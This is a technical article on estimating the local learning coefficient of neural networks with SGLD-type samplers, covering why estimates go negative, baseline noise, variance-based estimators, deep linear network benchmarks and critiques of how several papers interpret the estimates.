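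The geometry of the toy model suggests another reason why smaller steps helped. Chen and colleagues show that, in a version with four features, one arrangement lies in a region where the loss is exactly constant, so its λ is 0. The loss has no gradient there to hold the chain in place, so the chain drifts until it reaches an edge, where the gradient carries it to lower loss. Because there is no barrier to cross, even a perfectly tuned chain will probably leave if it runs for long enough and the spring pulling it back to its starting point is weak.

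A chain's drift depends on εk, the step size times the number of steps. The uniform settings give εk = 0.5, enough to move each weight by about 0.7, compared with an arrow length of about 1. The tuned settings for the highest-loss arrangements give 0.005, or about 0.07 per weight, so those chains covered a tenth of the distance despite taking more steps. If nβ was n/log n, these chains had time to settle only in directions with a curvature above about 1, so their estimates may leave out shallower directions.

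Lau and colleagues advise lowering the step size and lengthening the chain when it falls to lower loss. If a large step carried the chain over a barrier, a smaller step size removes the cause. But on a plateau, halving the step size ε and doubling the number of steps k leaves εk unchanged, so the chain is about as likely to reach the plateau's edge as before.

Chen and colleagues note that even the negative estimates rank the arrangements correctly, with lower estimates for more degenerate ones. But a chain that starts at a higher loss also has more room to fall, which can make its estimate more negative. In this model, arrangements with higher loss tend to have lower coefficients, so the fall in loss alone could produce the correct order. The order of the negative estimates could be wrong in a model without that relationship.

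### When the baseline is noisy

Suppose the per-example loss has a standard deviation of 1, and the software computes the baseline on one batch of 500 examples. The baseline then has a standard error of 1/√500, or about 0.045. Because λ̂ multiplies this error by nβ, it is typically off by about 207 when nβ = 4,621 and by about 1.3 when nβ = 30.

The same noise affects the recorded losses, but the estimator averages those over many batches. With 1,000 recorded batches at nβ = 4,621, the noise in them contributes an error of only about 6.5 to the estimate. The baseline loss comes from a single batch, so its error isn't averaged down. If all the chains share that batch, they share its error, so their estimates agree and R̂ looks fine. If each chain uses its own first batch, the error makes their estimates differ even though every trace looks normal.

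Computing the baseline on the full dataset, as Lau and colleagues do, removes this error and requires one pass through the data without gradients. Users of Timaeus' devinterp library can make this correction afterwards from the loss trace, without rerunning the chains. If a full pass takes too much compute, evaluating w* on each batch that the chain uses also helps. An example that is hard for every nearby network then raises both the loss at w* and the loss at the sampled weights, so its effect on the difference mostly cancels.

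Baseline noise is as likely to raise an estimate as to lower it, but the error is obvious only when the estimate comes out negative. Discarding or adjusting only the negative estimates can therefore bias the average upward. For example, if the true value is 100 and the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 207, about 31 percent of the estimates are negative. Discarding them raises the average to 207, and replacing them with zero raises it to 142. Keeping them unchanged gives the correct average of 100.

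### Three baselines for the same chains

Cai's five MNIST networks show how much the estimate depends on the baseline when a checkpoint is not a minimum. Cai saved each network before training and after each of 100 passes through the data (epochs), and ran five chains from every checkpoint at nβ = 10,000. The localization width equaled the typical size of a weight at that checkpoint.

With the checkpoint's own loss as the baseline, the usual choice, the average estimate was −15,513 before training and −3,161 after one epoch. It was negative through epoch 8 and positive from epoch 9. Dividing the estimate by nβ gives the chains' average loss minus the baseline loss. At the untrained network, the chains averaged 0.75 and the baseline was 2.30. The sampler had trained the network, cutting its loss by about two thirds, and the estimate measured that improvement.

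Cai also tried two other baselines on the same chains: the lowest loss the chain itself reached, and the lowest loss reached by a chain started from the final checkpoint. The table gives averages over the five networks, together with two variance-based estimates that need no baseline.

| Epoch | Checkpoint's own loss | Lowest loss on the chain | Lowest loss from the final checkpoint | Raw variance | Corrected variance |
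|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −15,513 | 319 | 7,069 | 5,709 | 4,650 |
| 1 | −3,161 | 235 | 4,323 | 3,084 | 1,385 |
| 8 | −3 | 189 | 2,045 | 2,041 | 303 |
| 9 | 15 | 184 | 1,924 | 1,955 | 296 |
| 40 | 253 | 117 | 503 | 801 | 180 |
| 100 | 373 | 91 | 91 | 559 | 228 |

The first baseline gives a curve that rises through training, and the other two give curves that fall. All three use the same sampled losses, so the curves differ only because of the baseline subtracted. Between epochs 40 and 100, for example, the average sampled loss fell by 0.041 and the checkpoint's own loss fell by 0.053, so the gap between them widened and the usual estimate rose. With a fixed baseline, the estimate from the same chains falls by 412.

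The usual estimate becomes positive at epoch 9, rising from −3 to 15, but the 15 is no more trustworthy than the −3. The training loss was still 0.24 at epoch 9 and would fall to 0.016 by the end, so the checkpoint was far from a minimum. This matters for any claim based on a curve from the middle of training.

The alternative baselines also have problems. Using the lowest loss on the chain always gives a positive estimate, whether or not the chain is near a minimum, because the lowest loss can never exceed the average. This baseline is also biased when the recorded losses are noisy, because the lowest value is likely to be one where the noise was negative. On the loss u², whose coefficient is 0.5, Cai got an estimate of 11.0 with noise of only 0.00025 in each recorded loss. In a large network, the chain may also never get near the bottom of the region, and then the estimate only measures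 how much the loss varied along the path. If the baseline is instead the final checkpoint's loss, the estimate for an earlier checkpoint includes all the improvement from later training.

### An estimate without a baseline

A different estimator avoids the choice. Cai takes it from Toru Imai, who proposed it in 2019:

λ̂ = (nβ)² · variance of the sampled loss.

Adding a constant to every loss leaves the variance unchanged, so no baseline is needed. The volume law gives the loss gap a mean of λ/(nβ) and a variance of λ/(nβ)², so the formula follows from the same argument as the usual one. Imai proved that the estimate approaches the true coefficient as the dataset grows, under the usual assumptions of singular learning theory.

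One of those assumptions is that the loss has a minimum. The purely linear loss has no minimum and no curvature, but the variance estimator still gives +(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ, the same size as the usual estimate with the opposite sign. Where the usual estimate is −9, the variance estimator gives +9. The positive value is arguably worse, because the user can't tell from it that anything is wrong.

The result is much better when there is a minimum near w* and the chain finds it. In the direction with slope g and curvature h, the variance estimator gives

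½(nβh/p)² + (nβ)²γ²g²/p³.

The second term comes from the slope and almost vanishes once nβh is well above γ. The table compares the two estimators for a slope of 0.1 and γ = 1.

| Curvature | nβ | Usual estimate | Variance estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | −9 | 9 |
| 0 | 4,621 | −213,500 | 213,500 |
| 1 | 30 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 4,621 | −22.6 | 0.50 |

With a curvature of 1, the coefficient at the bottom of the bowl is 0.5, and the variance estimator recovers this value even though w* isn't at the bottom. A network usually has both steep and flat directions. The estimator corrects the estimate for the steep ones but adds a spurious positive amount for the flat ones that still have a slope.

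Batch noise is the estimator's other weakness, because the formula multiplies the noise variance by (nβ)². Cai's correction, the Shift-Invariant Variance Estimator (SIVE), evaluates N separate batches at each sampled point. It computes the variance of the N losses at each point, averages this over the points, divides by N and subtracts the result from the variance of the points' mean losses. Cai proves that the correction is right on average for any fixed path, as long as the evaluation batches are independent and aren't the gradient batches used to move the chain.

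The correction works in the toy experiments. Cai used 64 evaluations per point at nβ = 10,000 and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.002 to each evaluation, which should add 6.25 to the variance estimate.

| Estimator | u² | u²v² |
|---|---|---|
| Usual estimate with the true minimum as baseline | 0.528 ± 0.006 | 0.398 ± 0.042 |
| Lowest noisy loss on the chain as baseline | 11.02 ± 0.45 | 10.98 ± 0.31 |
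| Raw variance | 6.83 ± 0.03 | 6.68 ± 0.09 |
| Corrected variance | 0.576 ± 0.036 | 0.431 ± 0.096 |

At these settings, the variance should be 0.554 for u² after allowing for the step size, and 0.425 for u²v² at this finite temperature. The corrected values are close to both. They vary more between trials than the usual estimate, by a factor of about six for u² and two for u²v², so an exact baseline is worth using when w* is a minimum.

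On MNIST the correction changed the shape of the variance curve. Noise made up 55.1 percent of the raw variance at epoch 1, 77.5 percent at epoch 40 and 59.2 percent at epoch 100. The raw variance fell between epochs 40 and 100 in all five networks. The corrected variance fell by 86 to 88 percent from epoch 1 to its lowest point, which came between epochs 37 and 49, and then rose by 28 to 39 percent. Cai repeated the test at four localization widths, and the fall and later rise appeared in 19 of the 20 combinations of network and width.

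These percentages are specific to Cai's setup. Each point used 512 batches of 64, or 32,768 examples drawn from a training set of 60,000. Evaluating every example once would have taken less than twice as much compute and left no batch noise to correct. SIVE is more useful for datasets too large to evaluate at every recorded point.

Cai doesn't interpret the late rise as a rise in the LLC. The correction removes noise from the measured losses, but not the effect of the slope at the checkpoint or the errors from step size, gradient noise or short chains. When Cai subtracted the part of each loss that the gradient at the checkpoint would predict, the late rise disappeared on average at every width, and at the main width it remained in only two of the five networks. The linear part and the remainder were strongly correlated, so the subtraction isn't a clean test, but it means the rise can't be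 attributed to curvature alone. Cai therefore calls the result a diagnostic that depends on the localization width, and notes that it comes from one architecture on one dataset.

The distance the chains travelled is another reason for caution. At the checkpoints Cai checked, it was within about 1 percent of the distance expected from the spring alone, so the loss evidently confined the chains in only a small share of directions. At the main width, the sampled networks were about as far from the checkpoint as the checkpoint was from having all its weights at zero.

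### Which remedies remove the cause?

Three checks help to find the cause of a negative estimate. The one that takes the least compute is to recompute the baseline loss on the full dataset. If the estimate is still negative, the next check is to run gradient descent from w*, without added noise, and multiply the drop in loss by nβ. A large result means that w* isn't a minimum, and it shows roughly how much the slope lowers the estimate. If descent barely reduces the loss but the chains do, they have probably left the neighborhood of w*, and the third check is to look at their loss traces. The traces of chains that have left tend to stay near the starting level for a while and drop at different times, whereas a slope at w* makes the loss fall in every chain from the first step.

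| Remedy | If w* is not a minimum | If the chain escaped | If the baseline is noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller steps, same number | Hides it by stopping the descent early | Removes it if large steps caused the escape, otherwise delays it | No effect |
| Shorter chains | Hides it in the same way | Avoids it, but may miss shallow directions | No effect |
| Larger γ | Hides it | Can prevent it, but changes the quantity | No effect |
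| Baseline on the full dataset | No effect | No effect | Removes it |
| Lowest loss on the chain as baseline | Hides it | Hides it | Replaces it with another bias |
| Variance estimator | Corrects steep directions only | Describes the region the chain reached | Removes it, but batch noise needs correcting |
| Clipping at zero | Hides it | Hides it | Hides it and biases averages upward |
| Dropping the negative result | Leaves an honest gap, if reported | Reasonable for single chains, under a fixed rule | Biases averages upward |
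| Training further before sampling | Removes it, but measures a different network | No effect | No effect |

Shortening the chain is a quick way to make an estimate less negative, but it doesn't change the slope that causes the problem. On the linear loss with nβ = 30 and γ = 1, a chain of 200 steps with ε = 0.001 has only reached −0.86 by its last step, and a longer chain would continue toward −9.

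Raising γ from 1 to 100 turns the −9 into −0.09 without making w* a minimum. It may not even change the sign. For a very stiff spring, Cai's formulas give

λ̂ ≈ (nβ/γ) · [trace(H)/2 − nβ‖g‖²],

so a larger γ shrinks the positive and negative parts together. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* reports a similar limit for the language model Pythia-1B. With standard localization, the samples moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. A spring strong enough to preserve the predictions left the loss with almost no influence on the samples.

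Dropping results is easiest to defend for individual chains that escaped. In theory, the sampler is confined to a neighbourhood where no point has lower loss than the checkpoint, and discarding chains that left it roughly enforces that boundary. The user should choose the rule for discarding chains in advance and report how many it removed. Lau and colleagues removed negative and divergent runs by hand from their ResNet18 experiments, and say these were too rare to alter the curves. If most chains from a checkpoint escape, the few that remain are an unusual sample, and it is better to report that the settings don't give a local estimate there.

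For a checkpoint that isn't a minimum, another option is to change the loss. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* replaces the loss on the observed text with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the checkpoint's predictions and those of each sampled network. This divergence is zero when the predictions match and positive otherwise, so the checkpoint is an exact minimum, its baseline is zero on every batch, and the estimate can't be negative. This removes the slope, which clipping doesn't do. But it also changes what the estimate measures, from how tightly the data constrain the parameters to how tightly the network's current predictions constrain them. The two agree if the network has learned the true distribution. They can differ greatly at an early checkpoint, because a network that predicts the data badly still minimizes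 the divergence from its own predictions.

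## How accurate are the estimates where the true value is known?

To check an estimate, we need a network whose learning coefficient is known exactly. Among networks with millions of parameters, the main examples are deep linear networks. These only multiply matrices, so they can compute only what a single matrix could, but their minima can still be highly degenerate because many changes to neighbouring matrices cancel out in the product.

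### Exact values for deep linear networks

In 2024, Miki Aoyagi published a formula for the smallest λ among a deep linear network's global minima. It covers any number of layers and any widths. If all N layers have width H, and the matrix to be learned has rank r, the formula simplifies to

λ = r(2H − r)/2 + (N + 1)(H − r)²/(4N) + c,

where c is a rounding correction between 0 and N/16. The table gives the values for width 100 and rank 20, where c is zero.

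| Layers | Parameters | Half the parameters | Smallest λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 4,200 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 50,000 | 3,560 |

With one layer, the minimum is non-degenerate and λ is half the number of parameters. Extra layers add parameters but lower λ. At ten layers, half the parameter count is 14 times the true λ, so an estimator can't do well on these networks just by counting their parameters.

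### The first large test

Lau and colleagues generated random networks in six size classes, from about a thousand parameters to 100 million. They drew the weights from a normal distribution and, with probability one half, reduced the rank of each matrix to a random value. Each network produced its own training data, so its weights were an exact minimum. The SGLD estimates followed the true values given by Aoyagi's formula across the whole range of sizes.

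The main plot has logarithmic axes, which make a 20 percent error hard to see. The results also leave out runs in which the chain "blew up". Lau and colleagues report 93 to 100 runs for each size class up to 10 million parameters and 54 for the largest. Available compute also limited the number of runs, so the failure rate can't be worked out from these counts.

The reference value is a more serious problem. Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest λ among all global minima, while the test used one randomly chosen minimum, whose λ could be higher. For example, if two layers have width 100, with the first invertible and the second of rank 20, changing the second matrix alone can move the product in any direction. The loss therefore curves upward in 10,000 directions and is exactly flat in the rest. The true coefficient at that minimum is 5,000, but the formula gives 4,200, so an estimate that matched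 the formula exactly would be 16 percent too low.

This case is common because the random procedure reduces exactly one of the two matrices in about half of all two-layer networks. Lau and colleagues acknowledged the mismatch and said they expected the coefficients of different minima to be close, but weren't certain.

### A benchmark with exact values at each point

Hitchcock and Hoogland fixed this by generating minima whose own coefficients they could calculate. They used a result by Simon Pepin Lehalleur and Richárd Rimányi that gives λ at any global minimum from the ranks of the layers and of every product of consecutive layers.

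The benchmark starts with matrices of zeros and ones, whose ranks are easy to read off. It then multiplies each layer by random invertible matrices on both sides, chosen so that they cancel between neighbouring layers. This makes the weights look less artificial but leaves all the ranks, and therefore λ, unchanged.

There are two kinds of test point:

- **Special points** have the smallest λ of any global minimum. Every layer has the same rank as the full product. Aoyagi's formula applies to them directly, so the benchmark can use networks with about 100,000, 1 million, 10 million and 100 million parameters.
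- **Generic points** have layers with separately chosen ranks and are usually less degenerate. Finding λ requires solving a series of integer optimization problems, and their number grows quickly with network size. These networks have at most five layers and about 10,000 parameters.

The benchmark compares five samplers. Plain SGLD uses one step size for every parameter. RMSPropSGLD keeps a running average v of each parameter's squared gradient and uses the step size ε/(√v + a), where a is a small constant that prevents division by zero. AdamSGLD does the same and also replaces the current gradient with a running average. Stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (SGHMC) gives the parameters a velocity, which friction slows. The stochastic gradient Nosé–Hoover thermostat (SGNHT) also uses a velocity but adjusts the friction as it runs.

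The quadratic bowl suggests why rescaling the steps helps. Along a direction whose curvature is well above the cutoff, the typical gradient grows as the square root of the curvature. If each direction corresponds to a single weight, dividing the step by that gradient turns a 10,000-fold difference in curvature into a 100-fold difference in settling speed, and shortens the required burn-in accordingly.

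RMSPropSGLD scales the gradient, the pull toward w* and the noise variance by the same factor, so γ and nβ mean the same as in plain SGLD. A value of ε tuned for plain SGLD can't be reused, though, because a parameter whose typical gradient is 0.01 has an actual step size of about 100ε. A step size that varies with position also strictly needs an extra correction term to preserve the local posterior, and the benchmark's pseudocode omits it.

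### What the sampler comparison found

Hitchcock and Hoogland measured the relative error, (λ − λ̂)/λ, over a range of step sizes. On special points in the 10-million-parameter class, every sampler had an average error near zero at some step size. But a significant fraction of the plain SGLD runs diverged at those step sizes.

This is a problem for anyone tuning SGLD without knowing the true value. The natural response to divergence is to lower ε, but here that moves it away from the values where the estimates are correct on average. A correct average is also weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because it includes only runs that returned a number, and overestimates on some networks can offset underestimates on others.

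RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and better combined low average error with low spread. The same held at 1 million and 100 million parameters, though their advantage was smaller at 100 million. The results were less clear at 100,000 parameters, so the best sampler may depend on network size.

RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD also fail differently. Above a certain step size, RMSPropSGLD's loss traces develop large spikes and its estimates rise orders of magnitude above d/2, the theoretical maximum for a model with d parameters. AdamSGLD gets worse gradually, and the problem isn't obvious from its traces. Hitchcock and Hoogland consider RMSPropSGLD's abrupt failure an advantage, because a user can notice it without knowing λ.

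The comparison between special and generic points used the smaller networks, with each sampler at its most accurate step size.

| Sampler | Special points | Generic points |
|---|---|---|
| SGLD | Underestimates | Accurate |
| RMSPropSGLD | Mild overestimate at most | Consistently overestimates |
| AdamSGLD | Mild overestimate at most | Consistently overestimates |
| SGHMC | Accurate on average | Accurate |
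| SGNHT | Accurate on average | Accurate |

All five samplers gave more scattered estimates at special points. SGHMC and SGNHT did best overall in these small networks, but RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD did better at special points in larger ones. Nobody knows whether the same is true at generic points, because the exact values there are too hard to compute. Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for the overestimates at generic points.

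Raising the step size didn't fix SGLD's underestimate at special points and mostly caused more numerical failures. The geometry of the loss is a plausible reason for the underestimate. In the ten-layer example above, directions with ordinary curvature contribute only 1,800 of the 3,560. The rest comes from directions in which the loss depends on a product of ten small matrices. Moving all ten by a distance δ changes the product by about δ¹⁰ and the loss by about δ²⁰. A chain that starts at w* must therefore move far along these directions before they contribute to the estimate, but the steep directions limit its step size.

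### Getting the order right

For many studies, it is enough to know which of two networks has the higher coefficient, so Hitchcock and Hoogland also measured the order preservation rate, the proportion of pairs that the estimates rank correctly. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD again did well over a wider range of step sizes in the larger models. They also ranked networks correctly at some step sizes too small to give accurate values, which supports using λ̂ for comparisons even when its absolute value is inaccurate.

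But the benchmark's comparisons are easier than most real ones. In the 10-million-parameter class, widths range from 500 to 2,000, and Aoyagi's formula gives coefficients from about 66,000 to 1.9 million. An estimator that was always within 30 percent of the true value would rank most pairs of these networks correctly, but it could easily misrank two checkpoints of one network whose coefficients differ by 5 percent.

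Furman and Lau ran a test closer to that use. They trained deep linear networks from small initial weights, which makes the network learn a matrix of rank one, then rank two, and so on. The loss drops at each transition, and a modified version of λ̂ rose at the same moments. So the estimate can detect a known change within one training run, although here the loss curve already shows it.

### The attention-head test

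Hitchcock and Hoogland trained a four-layer attention-only transformer to test whether the advantage carries over to a language model. They estimated the coefficient of individual attention heads over training, holding all other weights fixed, with four step sizes from 0.0001 to 0.003. For the head they show, the RMSPropSGLD curves agreed better across step sizes than the SGLD curves, and the loss traces had fewer spikes. When the step was too large, RMSPropSGLD returned NaN, whereas SGLD could return a plausible but inaccurate estimate with no obvious warning.

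No exact value exists for these heads, so the test measures only consistency, and RMSPropSGLD was also consistent when it overestimated at generic points. The result is still a good reason to prefer RMSPropSGLD when the main concern is an unnoticed failure. Other researchers have adopted preconditioning. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, for example, uses a preconditioned sampler of this type.

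### Why no convergence theorem applies

The standard convergence proofs for SGLD don't cover deep linear networks with two or more layers, because the gradient of their loss grows too fast. With a loss of x⁴, for example, one update without noise or a spring multiplies x by 1 − 2εnβx². Once x² exceeds 1/(εnβ), each update overshoots zero and lands farther from it than it started. Gaussian noise will eventually carry the chain into this region from any starting point, so the sampler has no long-run distribution to converge to, however small the step.

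In practice, a chain can need an enormous number of steps to reach the dangerous region. With nβ = 1,000 and ε = 0.00001, that region begins at a distance of 10 from the minimum, while the target distribution is only about 0.2 wide. The target density there is lower than at the minimum by a factor of e^(10 million), so a chain of 50,000 steps will almost certainly not reach it.

This suggests how a sampler with no global guarantee can still give accurate local estimates, but it doesn't explain the results for networks. A proof would have to bound the escape time in millions of dimensions, where steep directions may bring the dangerous region much closer. It would also have to show that the chain explores the degenerate directions around w* before escaping. Restricting the parameters to a bounded region might make a proof easier, but the experiments didn't impose one. For Hitchcock and Hoogland,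 the main open question is what determines the region a chain effectively covers.

### Nonlinear networks with known coefficients

Furman and Lau tested the estimates on deep linear networks in 2024 and wrote that checking them on nonlinear networks would need substantial new mathematics. Some exact values for nonlinear networks have since become available, but few have been used to test the sampler carefully.

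An early nonlinear test used addition modulo a prime p. Participants at a hackathon in Melbourne trained networks with roughly 500 to 8,000 neurons on this task and compared λ̂ with a theoretical prediction for an idealized network. The estimates grew linearly with p, as predicted, but were close to 8p instead of 4p, possibly because the trained networks contained several copies of the addition mechanism, whereas the prediction assumed one. For networks that had to memorize a random table, the estimates grew quadratically, roughly in line with the number of memorized entries up to p = 25. These results are good evidence that λ̂ can separate the two kinds of solution, but weaker evidence that the absolute values are right, because the factor of two remains unexplained.

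Cullen and colleagues later derived formulas for two-layer networks with a squared activation. Each hidden neuron has 3p weights in the modular addition task, and one combination of them can change without affecting the output. With K hidden neurons, a typical exact solution therefore has

λ = K(3p − 1)/2,

as long as the network isn't too wide. At such a solution, every direction is either curved or exactly flat, so a sampler only has to separate the two. The special points of deep linear networks are a harder test. A trained network may also reach a more structured solution, to which this formula doesn't apply. For that case Cullen and colleagues derive a separate formula, which they test through its dependence on p and K instead of its absolute value.

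The worst results come from *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*. Its networks have only two parameters, which determine one 2 × 2 weight matrix that every layer reuses. Between layers, the networks raise each value to a fixed power, which is 2 for the results in the table.

| Layers | Exact λ | SGLD estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.677 | 9.7% |
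| 2 | 0.250 | 0.154 | 38.4% |
| 3 | 0.107 | 0.038 | 64.5% |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.014 | 72.0% |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.006 | 75.2% |

With powers of 3 and 4, SGLD again underestimated every exact value, and it returned NaN for the largest networks. All runs used the same settings (ε = 0.00001, γ = 1 and five chains of 10,000 steps), without tuning them for each network.

Those settings probably explain much of the error. At five layers, the lowest-order terms in the loss have degree 62. A freely diffusing chain of this length typically moves each parameter by about 0.3, and 0.3⁶² is about 10⁻³², so the loss barely rises during most of the run. Localization probably contributes too. For a single parameter with loss x⁶², even a perfect sampler at γ = 1 and nβ = 10,000 would give an estimate about a fifth too low. The results show that one fixed setting can fail badly, but they leave open how well a tuned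 sampler would do.

Even so, the estimates correctly order 42 of the 45 pairs formed by the ten distinct networks with both an exact value and an estimate. The three reversals are all between neighbours in the true ranking. At two layers, for example, the true coefficient falls from 0.188 to 0.150 when the power rises from 3 to 4, but the estimate rises from 0.081 to 0.093.

### How far linear networks can stand in for transformers

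An attention head uses its query and key matrices only through their product, which determines how strongly each position attends to every other. In *Symmetries and Singularities*, Varadarajan, More and colleagues (2026) calculate the exact coefficient for these two matrices in a graph transformer, with all other weights frozen. They assume that another head of the same form, the teacher, generates the training targets, and that any small change to the product changes the attention pattern. Near the teacher's weights, the loss then behaves like the squared error of a two-layer linear network.

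Let H be the size of the vectors entering the head, q the head's internal dimension, and r the rank of the teacher's product. At a minimum where the unused columns of both matrices are zero,

λ = r(2H − r)/2 + [(H − r)(q − r) − ⌊(q − r)²/4⌋]/2,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The heads in Hitchcock and Hoogland's transformer have H = 256 and q = 32, which gives 16,384 query and key weights. For a block of that size, λ would be 7,680 at the full rank of 32, 5,856 at rank 16 and 3,968 at rank 0. Varadarajan and colleagues haven't run SGLD on this block, though they suggest doing so. It would be a useful test because it involves a real transformer component and has a known answer. They add that extending the analysis to a full transformer would take more work.

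For the rest of the network, linear networks are a less reliable guide. In a deep linear network, λ is always half the codimension of the set of minima, where the codimension is the number of parameters minus the dimension of that set. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that for other models this is only an upper bound. For example, the loss w⁴ has a single minimum, so half the codimension is ½, but λ is ¼. In the two-parameter networks above, the origin is the only minimum nearby, so half the codimension is 1, but the exact coefficients range from 0.75 down to 0.019. A sampler can therefore do well on every deep linear network without being tested on this stronger kind of degeneracy.

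The benchmark is easier than a trained transformer in other ways. The model can represent the true function, and the test points are exact minima, which a language model's checkpoint usually is not. The random matrices in the construction keep the nonzero singular values of every product of consecutive layers between about 0.37 and 2.7. This limits the spread of curvatures that the sampler has to handle, whereas training imposes no such limit.

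## What mistakes follow from reading the estimate as the learning coefficient itself?

For most networks nobody knows λ, so researchers can't check λ̂ directly. Instead, they draw conclusions by comparing λ̂ between networks or checkpoints, or with another measurement. Many of these conclusions hold up, but the ones that fail usually rely on a property that λ has and λ̂ doesn't.

### Comparing estimates made with different settings

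*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) estimates the learning coefficient in five experiments on small models and lists the sampler settings for each.

| Experiment | Step size, ε | Localization strength, γ | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 53 | 0.003 | 5 | 500 |
| Toy model of superposition | 0.0005 | 1 | 400 |
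| Polynomial regression | 0.001 | 1 | 2,000 |
| Low-rank linear network | 0.001 | 1 | 2,000 |
| Autoencoder | 0.00001 | 1 | 2,000 |

The list leaves out nβ. If nβ was 30 throughout, a direction with curvature 1 would contribute 0.49 to the estimate by the end of a chain in the low-rank network, but only 0.22 in the autoencoder, whose steps are 100 times smaller. If the two sets of estimates were plotted together, the autoencoders could look simpler partly because of their smaller step size.

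Within each experiment, Lakkapragada compares only networks that share settings, and the results are sensible. In the low-rank networks, which multiply a 100 × r matrix by an r × 100 matrix, theory gives λ = 100r − 0.5r². The fitted curve has the terms 87.3r − 0.43r², so its shape is right, but the two coefficients are 13 and 14 percent too small.

The grokking experiment depends on the size of λ̂ as well as the shape of its curve. Lakkapragada hypothesizes that the time a network takes to grok depends exponentially on the change in its free energy, nL_n + λ log n. Because λ̂ is used for λ in this sum, its size determines how much complexity counts against fit. With about 1,124 training examples, log n is about 7, so an error of 10 in the change in λ̂ shifts the free energy change by about 70. Of 500 networks, 168 grokked, and the trend among them had the predicted sign but fit the data poorly.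 Errors in λ̂ may partly explain that poor fit, though the hypothesis could also be wrong.

Comparing estimates from the same paper requires the same care. Lau and colleagues sampled their ResNet18 networks with ε = 2 × 10⁻⁷ and 3,000 steps when they varied the learning rate, but with ε = 5 × 10⁻⁸ and 2,000 steps when they varied the weight penalty. By the last step, a direction with curvature 1 would be 94 percent settled in the first set of networks and 37 percent in the second. They rightly compare networks only within a set.

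Estimates made with different sampler settings can still be compared if each is close to its own true λ. For deep linear networks, Lau and colleagues tuned the sampler once for each size class rather than for each network, and the estimates still roughly followed the theoretical values across classes. But this can be checked only where the true λ is known.

### Explaining a low estimate by degeneracy

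Lakkapragada's polynomial experiment is an example of treating a low λ̂ as evidence that λ itself is low. A polynomial of degree d has d + 1 coefficients, and fitting it by least squares gives a non-degenerate minimum with λ = (d + 1)/2. Lakkapragada fitted 500 data points with polynomials of degrees 1 through 1,000, using inputs between −1 and 1, −0.75 and 0.75, or −0.5 and 0.5. The estimates were below the theoretical value, and narrower intervals gave lower estimates. Lakkapragada explains the low estimates by saying that different coefficients can produce the same function on a restricted interval, which would make the model singular and lower λ.

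Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so they can't agree on a whole interval, however narrow. λ is the same for all three intervals.

The curvature cutoff γ/nβ explains the pattern without any degeneracy. For a cubic with evenly spread inputs and squared error, we can calculate the four curvatures and the estimate a perfect sampler would return at nβ = 30 and γ = 1.

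| Inputs between | Curvatures | λ̂ | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1 | 2.24, 0.92, 0.16, 0.033 | 1.64 | 2 |
| −0.5 and 0.5 | 2.01, 0.17, 0.011, 0.0007 | 1.04 | 2 |

Narrowing the interval makes the higher powers of x smaller, so their coefficients affect the loss less and contribute little to the estimate. At high degrees, the size of the dataset also limits the estimate. With 500 examples, the training loss curves in at most 500 directions, so λ̂ can't exceed 250 even with a perfect sampler, while λ at degree 1,000 is 500.5.

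Lakkapragada's conclusion is partly right, because on a narrow interval many coefficients barely matter at the scale the sampler explores, and λ̂ correctly reflects that. But this effect comes from small curvatures, so it gives no reason to expect singularities in other models with bounded inputs, such as image classifiers, which Lakkapragada suggests studying next.

### Counting the Hessian trace as independent confirmation

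Saghir, Raghavendra and colleagues (2024), in *NGD converges to less degenerate solutions than SGD*, trained image classifiers on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with ordinary SGD and with natural gradient descent (NGD). NGD rescales each step using an estimate of the local curvature, so it moves faster than SGD in flat directions. Over a range of network sizes, the networks trained with NGD had a higher λ̂ and a higher Hessian trace. Saghir and colleagues present both results as evidence that NGD finds less degenerate solutions.

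The second result adds less than it seems to, because under strong localization λ̂ is a multiple of the trace, so the two must agree on which network is higher. They also agree under weak localization if, when we order each network's directions by curvature, one network is at least as steep as the other at every rank. One network can therefore score higher on both measures than another with the same λ.

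Saghir and colleagues don't report γ or the sampler's step size, so we can't calculate how close their estimates were to the trace. They also say β is typically set to log n, but the standard value is 1/log n. This is probably a slip, but using log n with MNIST's 60,000 training images would make nβ about 121 times too large.

In one of their observations, though, λ̂ levelled off during training while the trace kept falling, which couldn't happen if localization dominated in every direction.

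They also tested the optimizer's effect more directly by training a network with SGD until its loss and λ̂ had stabilized, then continuing from the same weights with either SGD or NGD. The estimate often rose under NGD and stayed level or rose more slowly under SGD. Raising SGD's learning rate by a factor of 100 didn't raise λ̂, so larger steps alone don't explain the difference. But it made the training loss drop sharply, so the starting weights weren't yet at a minimum. This weakens the case for reading the estimates as values of λ, although the difference between the optimizers still suggests that NGD moves to a steeper part of the landscape.

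The Hessian measures and λ̂ clearly differ in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024), another version of the paper cited earlier for its tuning advice. Hoogland and colleagues trained a transformer with about 50,000 parameters on in-context linear regression, where the network must work out a linear rule from examples in its input. Around step 20,000, the Hessian's trace and largest curvature began to fall while λ̂ was still rising. Around step 120,000, both began to rise while λ̂ was falling. The Hessian measures revealed only one of the four stage boundaries that the team found with λ̂.

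So λ̂ wasn't a rescaled trace in that network. It might still have been a function of the Hessian, because a direction with curvature far above the cutoff contributes almost ½ however steep it gets. A better test would be to calculate ½ Σ nβh_i/(nβh_i + γ) from the network's curvatures and compare it with λ̂. If the two agreed, λ̂ would provide no information beyond what the Hessian already contains.

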